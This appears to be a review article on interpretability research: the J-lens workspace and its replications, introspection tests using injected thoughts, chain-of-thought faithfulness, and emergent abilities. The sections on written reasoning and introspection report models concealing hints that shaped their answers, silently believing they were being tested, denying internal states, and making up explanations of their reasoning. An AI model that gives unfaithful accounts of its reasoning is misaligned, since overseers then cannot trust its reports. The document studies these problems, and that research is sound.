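Outsiders can't examine Claude's activations, so Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team, worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They built the J-lens from only 25 texts because Anthropic had found in tests that ten work almost as well as a thousand.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
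|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Thinking of something while copying a sentence | Moderate success |
| A distinct band of workspace layers | Similar but less clean, perhaps two or three overlapping bands |
| Prompts in other languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Misspelt words | Replicated |
| Associated concepts | Low scores, though relevant words did show up |
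| Two-step factual recall | Swapping the middle step had a weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda counts the associated concepts as a success because the test accepted only one word as correct. The poetry and arithmetic failures may come from mistakes in the experiment or from Qwen being a weaker model. The arithmetic failure is still awkward because Nanda had found the ordered steps in Claude particularly convincing.

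The result for two-step recall matters most because it fits a rival explanation. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might get from champagne to a general idea of Frenchness, separately determine that the answer should be a capital, and add the two together to get "Paris", without ever passing through "France" as a step. Swapping the vector for "France" with another country's would still change the answer, because the "France" vector also contains Frenchness. A simpler possibility is that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are similar, so changing one partly changes the other.

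Both explanations predict that swapping the answer should work at least as well as swapping the middle step. In Claude, it worked less well at the layers between the two steps, so Nanda thinks both explanations are probably wrong there. In Qwen, it did work at least as well, but Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved closely related pairs such as France and Paris. Until someone repeats the test on harder questions with a stronger open model, the best evidence that the J-space carries steps of reasoning comes from Claude alone. Nanda's team built a rough J-lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight processors, so the computing required shouldn't be an obstacle.

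Nanda also doubts some of the evidence from other languages. When Claude answers in Chinese, the J-lens shows English words, which could mean that Claude does some of its thinking in English. But English and Chinese words with the same meaning probably have similar vectors, and the English vectors may rank higher only because they are longer.

The team also found that Qwen's single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean" appeared in the J-lens when it read ambiguous sentences. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun, but when the team steered its activations away from those tokens, it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. This might be a sign of the model deciding to work out what a sentence means, but the evidence comes from a few hand-picked prompts, and deleting the tokens instead of steering away from them had little effect.

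Nanda accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives access to part of it, but takes no strong view on whether this memory resembles a global workspace.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that can be conflated under the phrase "global workspace". The weakest is that some representations are privileged, in that the model can report them, adjust them on request and use them flexibly. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what its contents affect. The strongest is that this stream is a workspace as described by global workspace theory, which means that it receives input from specialised modules, has limited capacity and broadcasts its contents to every module.

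They accept the claim about privileged representations because of the swap, instruction and ablation experiments. They find the evidence for a single stream suggestive but not convincing. Some of that evidence concerns capacity. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, but many are near-synonyms. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six recent ones were present at any time across all layers, and only one or two in a single layer. The J-space also seems to hold one topic at a time. When Claude read a list of animals, the J-space filled with animal words, including some Claude hadn't reached yet, and then emptied within a few words when the list changed to colours.

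The J-lens can only find concepts that have a single-token name. If the workspace also holds "sheepdog", or a dog as the one who bites, the lens will miss it and the count of concepts will be too low. A J-lens reading is also just a list. It can include "dog", "man" and "bit" but not who bit whom, so it doesn't show whether the workspace solves the binding problem.

The evidence for broadcasting has a similar weakness. Gurnee and colleagues found that feed-forward layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. They also identified the 1% of attention components that copy J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully from one position to another. Switching these off removed about a third of the top words from the J-lens at the worst-affected layers, compared with 14% for other components. Claude's next-token predictions changed at only 5% of positions.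 But a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later text will find influential ones, even if they get their influence in unrelated ways. Butlin and colleagues imagine some representations that are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with hardly any contact between the two. The copying scores are also averages, so the attention components might relay only fragments of the J-space.

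Nobody has shown that the rest of Claude consists of separate modules, and without modules it isn't clear what a full workspace would broadcast to. Butlin and colleagues don't object to Anthropic's use of the term, and they point out that the traditional picture of a workspace may be idealised even for the brain.

### Tests from the study of human consciousness

Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic and call the discovery a landmark. They suggested that Anthropic give Claude the tests they use on human volunteers and patients, and Anthropic ran several of them before publication.

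The most distinctive prediction of their theory is that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. A picture flashed too faintly for someone to notice causes a brief wave of activity in specialised parts of the brain. If the picture is slightly stronger, activity suddenly spreads through much of the brain about a quarter of a second later. They call this sudden spread ignition. To look for it in a model, they would show the model an image at gradually rising contrast. If the J-space works the same way, its contents should switch on at a threshold while activity in earlier layers rises smoothly. At the threshold, some trials should show the full response and others almost none. A smooth rise everywhere would mean the model lacks this feature.

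Gurnee and colleagues tried a variant with text. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, they replaced the country's input vector with a blend of two:

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, activations in the early layers moved gradually from country B to country A. From about layer 38, they stayed near country B and then switched sharply to country A. With the most ambiguous blends, the J-space settled on one country in some sentences and the other country in others, with few cases in between. These results fit ignition, but the rest of the activation behaved the same way slightly later, so the pattern isn't specific to the J-space. Choosing between two strong interpretations is also different from detecting a faint one. Nobody has reported a result for the test with images.

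Because the human workspace holds so little, doing two demanding things at once slows people down. Dehaene and Naccache suggested asking the model to hold two concepts in mind. Interference between them would indicate a shared bottleneck, while a lack of it would suggest separate stores or plenty of room. Claude could think about citrus fruits and farm animals together while copying a sentence, and the two appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. Fruit and the answer to 3² − 2 hardly ever appeared at the same token. The answer also reached the top of the J-lens less often, in 72% of trials instead of 95%. Claude seems to have a limit on calculating while holding something else in mind, but a much looser one than people have.

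The local–global test uses sequences of sounds such as AAAAB. The B is a local surprise because it breaks the run of As. After someone has heard the whole sequence many times, they expect the B, and a fifth A in its place is a global surprise. The brain detects local surprises even in sleep or coma, but detects global ones only when the person is conscious. A researcher could give a model many AAAAB sequences, ablate the J-space, and see what the model predicts after four As. Going back to predicting A would show that the longer pattern depends on the J-space, while still predicting B would show that the J-space isn't necessary for it. No result exists yet. A model might well predict B without a workspace, since attention can look up what followed the last four As, much as it finds "Sally" after "Aunt".

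In trace conditioning, a short gap separates a tone from the puff of air to the eye that it predicts. People and animals can learn the link without awareness if the two overlap, but learning seems to require awareness if a second or so passes between them, presumably because something has to hold the tone in mind. Jack Lindsey, the lead researcher on the Anthropic project, devised a similar test for Claude. It uses word sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that "violin" at the start always means "river" at the end, with a varying number of irrelevant words between them. If ablating the J-space impairs performance only when there is a gap, the J-space helps to carry information across it. Equal impairment with and without a gap would point to general harm. Preliminary results are promising, with impairment at longer gaps and none when the words are adjacent, but Anthropic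 has given no figures. The task may also simply be harder with longer gaps, so the test needs a comparison with random ablations that do as much harm to equally difficult tasks.

The clearest result comes from a test of avoidance. An unnoticed cue can lead people to say a word, but they have to be aware of the word to avoid it deliberately. Claude read "Their trip included croissants, the Louvre, and a climb up the famous iron tower" and then had to name either the country described or a different one. If avoidance needs the workspace and naming doesn't, ablating the J-lens vector for "France" should harm only avoidance. After ablation at layers 38 to 54, Claude could still name France, but the rate at which it said "France" when told not to rose about fivefold over 63 such items. Ablating the vector for a different country had a much smaller effect. At layers 75 to 92, ablation made Claude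 less likely to say "France" under either instruction, as you would expect if those layers prepare the next word. The result at the earlier layers is hard to explain if J-lens vectors are merely tendencies to say words, because removing a tendency to say "France" should not make Claude say it more often.

The remaining proposal is to look for signs that the J-space registers errors, confidence and the limits of the model's knowledge. When Claude tried not to think of the Golden Gate Bridge while copying a sentence, "bridge" still appeared in its J-lens, along with "damn". In 40 such trials with different concepts, "damn" appeared 82% of the time and words beginning with "fail" 93% of the time. In the base model, the figures were 30% and 17%. Neither kind of word appeared when Claude was told to think of the concept. But the forbidden concept came up in nearly every trial, so we can't tell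 whether "damn" was a reaction to failure or to being forbidden something. A better test would use a task that Claude gets right about half the time, such as difficult sums, and check whether these words appear mainly after its mistakes.

### Would any text predictor show this?

The harshest criticism comes from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a summary of the dispute, quotes him as saying that the researchers dropped most requirements for a workspace and kept those that "naturally go along with reportability". He also objects that the logit lens already finds much of the same structure, and that the researchers drew the boundaries of the workspace layers after seeing the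 data.

The point about the logit lens is about how new the method is, not whether the structure exists. If anything, finding the structure with two methods makes it more credible. The point about boundaries is partly right. The experiment with blended countries showed a change at about layer 38 without using the J-lens, but no comparable evidence confirms where the workspace ends.

The charge that everything follows from reportability is more serious. Any network that predicts text must have internal directions that make particular words more likely, and the J-lens is designed to find them. It would therefore be unsurprising that editing these directions changes the model's output, or that they affect a lot of later processing. Some of the results follow almost automatically, including the finding that Claude names whichever sport is strongest in its J-lens.

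Other results don't follow from the definition of the J-lens, such as the finding that swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes a currency from the peseta to the franc, or that Claude needs "France" in its J-space to avoid saying it. Any good text predictor might still develop these properties. Nanda expected something similar, because intermediate results have to pass through the residual stream, and a consistent direction for each concept lets many parts of the network use it. In that case the J-space would be a real feature of how such networks think, but weaker evidence of any special likeness to the brain.

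Gurnee and colleagues don't know when in training the J-space forms or how it changes with model size. Researchers could run the same experiments on a family of open-weight models, from an untrained network to one that reliably answers two-step questions. If models that can't reason showed the same broadcasting, limited capacity and sharp switching, those signs would be poor evidence of a workspace like the brain's. If the signs grew stronger along with the ability to combine facts, the workspace explanation would gain a lot of support.

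### Finding a workspace without the lens

Researchers could also avoid the circularity by choosing the representations without reference to words. They would derive a vector for each of several hundred concepts, including many with no single-token name, by averaging activations over texts that imply the concept. For each vector, they would separately measure whether the model can report the concept, whether it can use the concept to answer an unfamiliar question, whether an instruction can activate the vector, and how many later components respond to it.

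If there is one workspace, a concept that scores high on one of these measures should usually score high on the others, even among concepts the J-lens can't detect. If the measures turned out to be unrelated, Claude and similar models would have several kinds of accessible information that only seem alike when examined with the J-lens, which was built for words.

A second experiment would test whether different kinds of content compete for room. The model would hold a varying number of concepts of one kind, such as places in a story, while it worked on a problem of another kind, such as a sum. If both shared a single stream with limited room, each additional place should make the sum's intermediate results less likely to enter, and the sum should displace some of the places. If concepts interfered only with others of their own kind, Butlin and colleagues' picture of separate accessible sets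 would be closer to the truth.

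## Are models' reports about their own thinking true?

Reading a model's activations takes special tools and access to its weights, so asking the model how it reached an answer would be much easier. Psychologists do something similar when they have people think aloud while solving a problem and use the transcript, called a verbal protocol, as data about the steps. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes studying models through long conversations, in which the model would work out what the researcher doesn't yet understand and adapt its explanations to that.

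But a language model has learned from a vast number of human descriptions of thinking, so it can give a plausible account of its reasoning without drawing on anything that happened inside it. Models' reports are unreliable even about simpler facts about themselves. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the background instructions that normally tell them. They gave the right family but not the right version. Claude Fable 5.2 also rated its own general ability about the same as the smaller Haiku 5.5 rated its own. Variengien suspects that these answers come mainly from text about older models. A report about reasoning could go wrong in the same way, so researchers need a way to check it that doesn't rely on the model's own account.

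### Written reasoning

A chain of thought looks like a verbal protocol, but the model may have reached its answer without using the text, or the text may omit something that influenced the answer. One fault can occur without the other. For example, a model that assesses loan applications might need its written sums to reach a decision but also be influenced by the applicant's name without mentioning it.

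In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If the model still gave the same answer, it probably hadn't needed the altered steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserted errors, and concludes that the reasoning's influence on the answer depends on how difficult the task is. That makes sense if a model can solve an easy problem in one forward pass but has to write down the intermediate results of a hard one.

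Researchers usually test whether a model's report is complete by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added remark, such as that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the remark. Some answers change by chance, so they also need to measure how often that happens without a hint. Suppose 40 answers out of 100 switch to the hinted option and 5 would have done so anyway. The hint then caused about 35 of the switches, and if the model reported using it in 7 of those, its disclosure rate would be 20%.

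Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models this way in 2025. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that the rate at which the models disclosed using the hint was often below 20%. In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still described such admissions as a minority of cases. There has been some progress. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. But that comparison used only one kind of hint, and the models date from around the start of 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

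The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. At least one of the two arguments must be an inaccurate account of what produced the answer.

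When a model doesn't mention a hint, we can't tell from the text whether it represented the hint as a reason but left it out, or never represented it as a reason. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description, so a good description has to contain enough information to rebuild it. In Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

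Explanations that a model gives after answering are even less reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, falsely claimed that it had carried the one. Its training text contained many explanations of the school method of addition, but presumably none of the method Haiku actually used. Researchers knew the claim was false only because they had already traced the computation, which nobody has done for most reports.

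### Injecting a thought

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic got around this in 2025 by putting a known state into a model and checking whether the model reported it. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens the technique to "targeted digital neurosurgery".

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, starts by finding the activation pattern for a concept, such as bread. The model receives the prompt "Tell me about bread", and Lindsey records its activation $a_c$ just before it replies. Subtracting the average activation $\bar a$ for many other words leaves a vector for bread. In the test itself, Lindsey adds this vector to the residual stream $h$ at one layer:

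$$v_c = a_c - \bar a, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_c$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. The prompt explains that researchers can inject thoughts into the model's network, then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported a thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before writing the injected word. At the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It reported no thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. (With no false alarms in $n$ trials, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, or 3% here.)

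The success rate depended heavily on the injection's strength and the prompt. The model missed weak injections, and strong ones took over its output. One injection of "dust" led it to report a faint speck of dust instead of a thought about dust. When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection.

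### What the models detect

The simplest rival explanation is that an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to anything. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injections that pushed the model towards "yes" on the question about thoughts pushed it just as much on questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" Lindsey had tried a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers.

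*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) looked for subtler versions of this bias in two much larger open-weight models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, not counting incoherent responses. Neither model gave a false alarm, though there were only 30 and 50 trials without an injection. But at many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought. Even at one of the better layers, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected its own injections more often than it agreed with either claim, so some real detection seems to remain, but the bias is strong.

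Another possibility is that the injection affects the output directly. The vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread", so naming the concept proves little. Lederman and Mahowald's results support this explanation for naming but not for detection. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the injected concept was. Correct names came later in the response than wrong ones. When the injection stopped before the model began to answer, the model detected about as many injections, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was at later layers. The models could apparently detect an injection without identifying the concept.

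Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models even recognize an injection as an injection. They added trials that left the activations alone but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Lindsey's basic result had replicated in both Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, yet both models often described these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the two cases. The models may simply detect that something is unusual. Their reports could still depend on internal states, since an odd prompt produces odd activations, but they don't reliably identify the cause.

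Asking a model where an injection occurred, rather than whether one did, removes the incentive to say yes. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, gave three open-weight models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one or none of them, and asked which. The models chose the right word in 44% to 66% of injection trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. They did not do as well when the concept's name was written into the prompt instead, so they weren't just reacting to an odd word. But Llama had a serious problem with false alarms. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, it correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

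Zou and colleagues also traced how the models produce their answers. One small group of attention components influences whether the model reports a position, and one or two later components help select which position. When the researchers redirected the later components' attention to a different word, the models usually reported that word instead. This is better evidence than any success rate that the reports depend on internal states, because it identifies part of the mechanism connecting the state to the report.

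The route may be quite undemanding. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected a vector into one of nine sentences and compared the model's answer with a linear probe's:

| OLMo 3 32B | Probe finds the sentence | Model finds the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training (8.4 billion tokens) | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

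The probe did better than chance even on a network with random weights, so an injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find. A model that learns to report injections may therefore have no access to subtler things, such as how it adds. The model's score also fell to 37.7% when the researchers injected the vector six layers later.

Other experiments detected changes inside models that the models don't report. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open-weight models, and none distinguished real interventions from shams by more than a negligible margin. Probes identified the same interventions with up to 95.8% accuracy (chance was 50%). *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected pain state that changed a model's behaviour and could still be detected where the model formed its answer. The model could learn to name this state without error,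 but otherwise it rarely reported the state more often than in matched controls.

Models' denials are no more trustworthy than their claims. Some models may detect more than they report, because developers often train chat models to deny having thoughts. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found internal signs that a Qwen model had detected injections it denied, and a more informative prompt raised its detection rate from under 1% to about 40%. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that is associated with refusing requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

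Shiller (2026) repeats many of these experiments in a review, *LLM Introspection*, calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection. That seems right for open-weight models. Shiller adds that the most promising candidates are models that outsiders can't examine, and that it is now up to their developers to show that these models are different.

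### People also make up reasons

People's reports about their own thinking are less reliable than they might seem. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the right but said they chose it for the quality of its fabric. Similarly, if the right answer is always the first option in the examples given to a language model, the model starts to favour the first option but gives other reasons for its answers.

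In experiments on choice blindness, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain their choice. Most people didn't notice the swap, and some cited features of the face they had rejected.

In a similar experiment, Lindsey forced Claude Opus 4.1 to answer a question with an unrelated word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the model's activations before the word, Claude more often said it had meant the word and invented a reason. Injecting the vector after the word, or injecting an unrelated concept, had no such effect. The invented reason was false, but Claude's judgement about whether it meant the word seems to draw on a record of what it was about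 to say.

An invented explanation doesn't show that a model lacks introspection, any more than it shows that a person does. Lederman and Mahowald think their models fit Nisbett and Wilson's account quite well, because they detect that something has happened but make up an explanation of what it was. People's verbal reports have the same weakness, and psychologists generally trust what people say while solving a problem more than their later explanations of why they did something.

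### What would count as introspection

Lindsey requires a report to meet four criteria. Singh and colleagues add a fifth, privileged access, which rules out reports that the model could base on the prompt alone.

| Criterion | A report that fails it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: the report is correct | Haiku says that it carried the one |
| Grounding: a different state would have led to a different report | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because its developers trained it to |
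| Internality: the model doesn't infer the state from its own output | A model notices that it keeps writing about bread |
| Privileged access: the prompt doesn't give the state away | A model predicts its reaction to a sentence from the sentence's obvious meaning |
| Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state | A model completes "I am thinking about" with "love" because an injection made that word likely |

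It is easy to overlook whether a model has privileged access to its own states. In one experiment, Li Ji-An and colleagues computed labels from a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input vectors alone, before the model had processed them, and it predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The model may therefore have predicted the labels from the sentences, without access to its own activations.

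The evidence of privileged access is better when models predict their own behaviour. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a similar advantage in leading models. However, Siyuan Song and colleagues found that models' judgements of grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Binder's model might also have succeeded by working out what it would do, which requires no record of how it reached an earlier answer.

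Grounding is harder to establish for a state that nobody injected. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to have certain preferences, then asked about them in a separate conversation. The models acted on the preferences long before they could describe them accurately. Once they could, the behaviour and the description seemed to depend partly on the same internal components, as expected if the description is grounded.

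The greatest disagreement is over metacognitive representation. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The report would be accurate, but the program wouldn't represent its own states as such. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a less demanding definition that doesn't require direct access, partly because people may understand themselves by interpreting their own behaviour with the theory of mind they use for others.

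Accuracy and grounding matter most to a researcher who only wants to know how a model solved a problem, and a report that hasn't passed either test is only a hypothesis. Kim and colleagues suggest questioning a model while changing its internal parts, much as surgeons talk to an awake patient during brain surgery. The researcher could then compare each answer with the known change. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation is a poor way to get a complete explanation and may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives.

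### Testing all the criteria together

One experiment could apply all five criteria to a state the model formed itself. The model would choose a fruit from a list without naming it, and keep it in mind while copying an unrelated sentence. Researchers would identify the fruit from the activations, using a method they had tested on other trials, and then ask the model which fruit it had chosen. A second model would read the same text and guess. Since the text contains no clues to the choice, the first model should be right much more often. If its activations held no stable choice and it still confidently named a fruit, it would be making the answer up.

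In some trials, the researchers would swap the fruit for another partway through the copying, then leave the activations alone before asking their question. If the report is grounded, the model should name the new fruit. They would also ask whether the fruit had changed or, in half of these trials, whether it had stayed the same, so that a tendency to say yes wouldn't help. Comparison trials would have no swap, a random change of equal size, or a sentence that mentions a different fruit.

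A model could pass all these tests with a simple change detector. As a last step, researchers would therefore look for an internal state that represents "my choice changed" and alter only that. If the model then reported a change but could still give the colour of the fruit it had in mind, it would be representing the fruit separately from what had happened to its own choice. If researchers could never alter one without the other, the experiment would give no evidence that the model has more than a memory it can put into words.

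## Do cognitive abilities appear suddenly, and what in training produces them?

Most of the experiments so far examined finished models. To find out where an ability came from, researchers have to compare models of different sizes or study the checkpoints that developers save during training. The first approach led to a long dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly.

### The jump and the scoring rule

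*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of abilities that seemed to appear abruptly with scale, and argued that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted them. In one task, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which shared that basic design, beat chance once it had 540 billion parameters.

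Arithmetic is another well-known case. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that accuracy in adding three-digit numbers rose from 1% with 6 billion parameters to 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the expected score is

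$$\text{accuracy} = p^{L}$$

For a ten-token answer, raising $p$ from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the score from about 0.11 to 0.60. An equal improvement from 0.50 to 0.65 raises it only from 0.001 to 0.013, and a model with a success rate of 0.001 would usually get every question wrong on a 100-question test. Steady improvement in per-token accuracy therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by a sudden jump in the score.

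The addition figures fit this well. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean that the models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. Per-digit accuracy would then have risen by about 19 percentage points per doubling in model size at first and 13 after that, without a sudden jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the idea on real outputs. When they scored GPT-3's sums by how many digits needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they wrote more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for the BIG-bench tasks appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model gave the right option the highest probability, and none otherwise.

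The reply shows that a jump in a score is poor evidence of a jump in the model, but the model may still change abruptly inside. Wei and colleagues had already discussed scoring rules and called them an incomplete explanation at best, partly because classification tasks also showed jumps. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the reply didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared checkpoints by how well they predicted text. On two sets of exam questions, the probability of the right answer rose sharply only after prediction error fell below a certain level. That probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring rule can't fully explain these sudden gains.

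### Identical training, different outcomes

Most comparisons of model sizes use one model per size, which hides the effect of chance. Training runs with the same data and design can differ in their seeds, the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the text. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds per model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

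At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. Someone who trained only one model at each size would see a sudden jump once success became more likely than failure. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right. A given run either learns to handle longer sums or doesn't, but the odds of success change smoothly over most sizes. The one real threshold was in the number of layers. No single-layer network succeeded, and a group of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, though most runs at that depth still failed. Nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times, so it is unclear how much luck matters at that scale.

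Krakauer and colleagues think that people arguing about jumps miss what emergence means in other sciences. Engineers can use pressure and density to predict how water flows without tracking molecules. On this view, a property is emergent when a system becomes organised so that a few coarse variables predict its behaviour and the fine details no longer matter. A jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last loop, but nobody would call its sudden success emergent.

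They also distinguish systems such as crystals, where simple parts produce complex structure, from systems that take in complex structure from outside. Language models are of the second kind, so they may simply have learned an impressive ability from their training text. Showing emergence would require finding the coarse variables inside the network. They regard Othello-GPT's record of the board as a candidate, but doubt that it is compact or that the network uses it. Their doubt about compactness is reasonable, but their doubt about use seems too strong, since researchers have changed such networks' moves by editing the record.

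The demand for internal variables is a good one for studying cognition, because the working sense of cognition used here requires the same kind of evidence. Whether the text "taught" the ability matters less, as with the child who learns long division.

### A mechanism that forms before it shows

Test scores alone don't show whether a mechanism formed suddenly, or formed slowly and only later affected the answers. The clearest example of slow formation is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later starts to get new ones right.

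Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this in the kind of small transformer that adds by rotating around a circle. Its clock had 113 hours, and it trained on 30% of the possible sums, over and over. They found that the finished network gives each candidate answer $c$ to $a + b$ a score of roughly

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

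where $k$ takes five values and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each wave. Every wave peaks at the right answer but comes close to its peak at some wrong ones, and adding the five together makes the right answer stand out.

Knowing this, the researchers could measure how much the network relied on the five waves at different points in training. They deleted the waves and saw how much worse it did on the sums it had trained on. They also deleted everything except the waves and saw how well it did.

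| Passes through the training sums | Inside the network | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums without using the waves | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It relies more and more on the waves | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It sheds the memorised answers | Jumps to nearly 100% |

The sudden success came from removing the memorised list after the rotation method had formed. Training penalised large weights, and the rotation method needs smaller weights than the list does. Without that penalty or a similar one, the networks never grokked. With enough training examples, the delay disappeared.

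This result shows that a sudden change in behaviour can follow a long, gradual change inside the model. It's less useful for forecasting, because the researchers had to know the finished algorithm before they could measure its growth, and even then they couldn't predict when the jump would come.

### Following open models through training

A language model reads most of its text only once or a few times, so it might not grok at all. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found something similar to grokking, but the model moved from memorising to generalising at different times for different groups of text, rather than all at once.

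Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for a delay between getting grammar right in familiar phrases and getting it right in new ones. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters on web text, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and tested whether each checkpoint gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a matching ungrammatical one. They then separated the pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from the rest. On five kinds of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy on the pairs with familiar phrases first. Random divisions of the same pairs rarely produced a lag that long.

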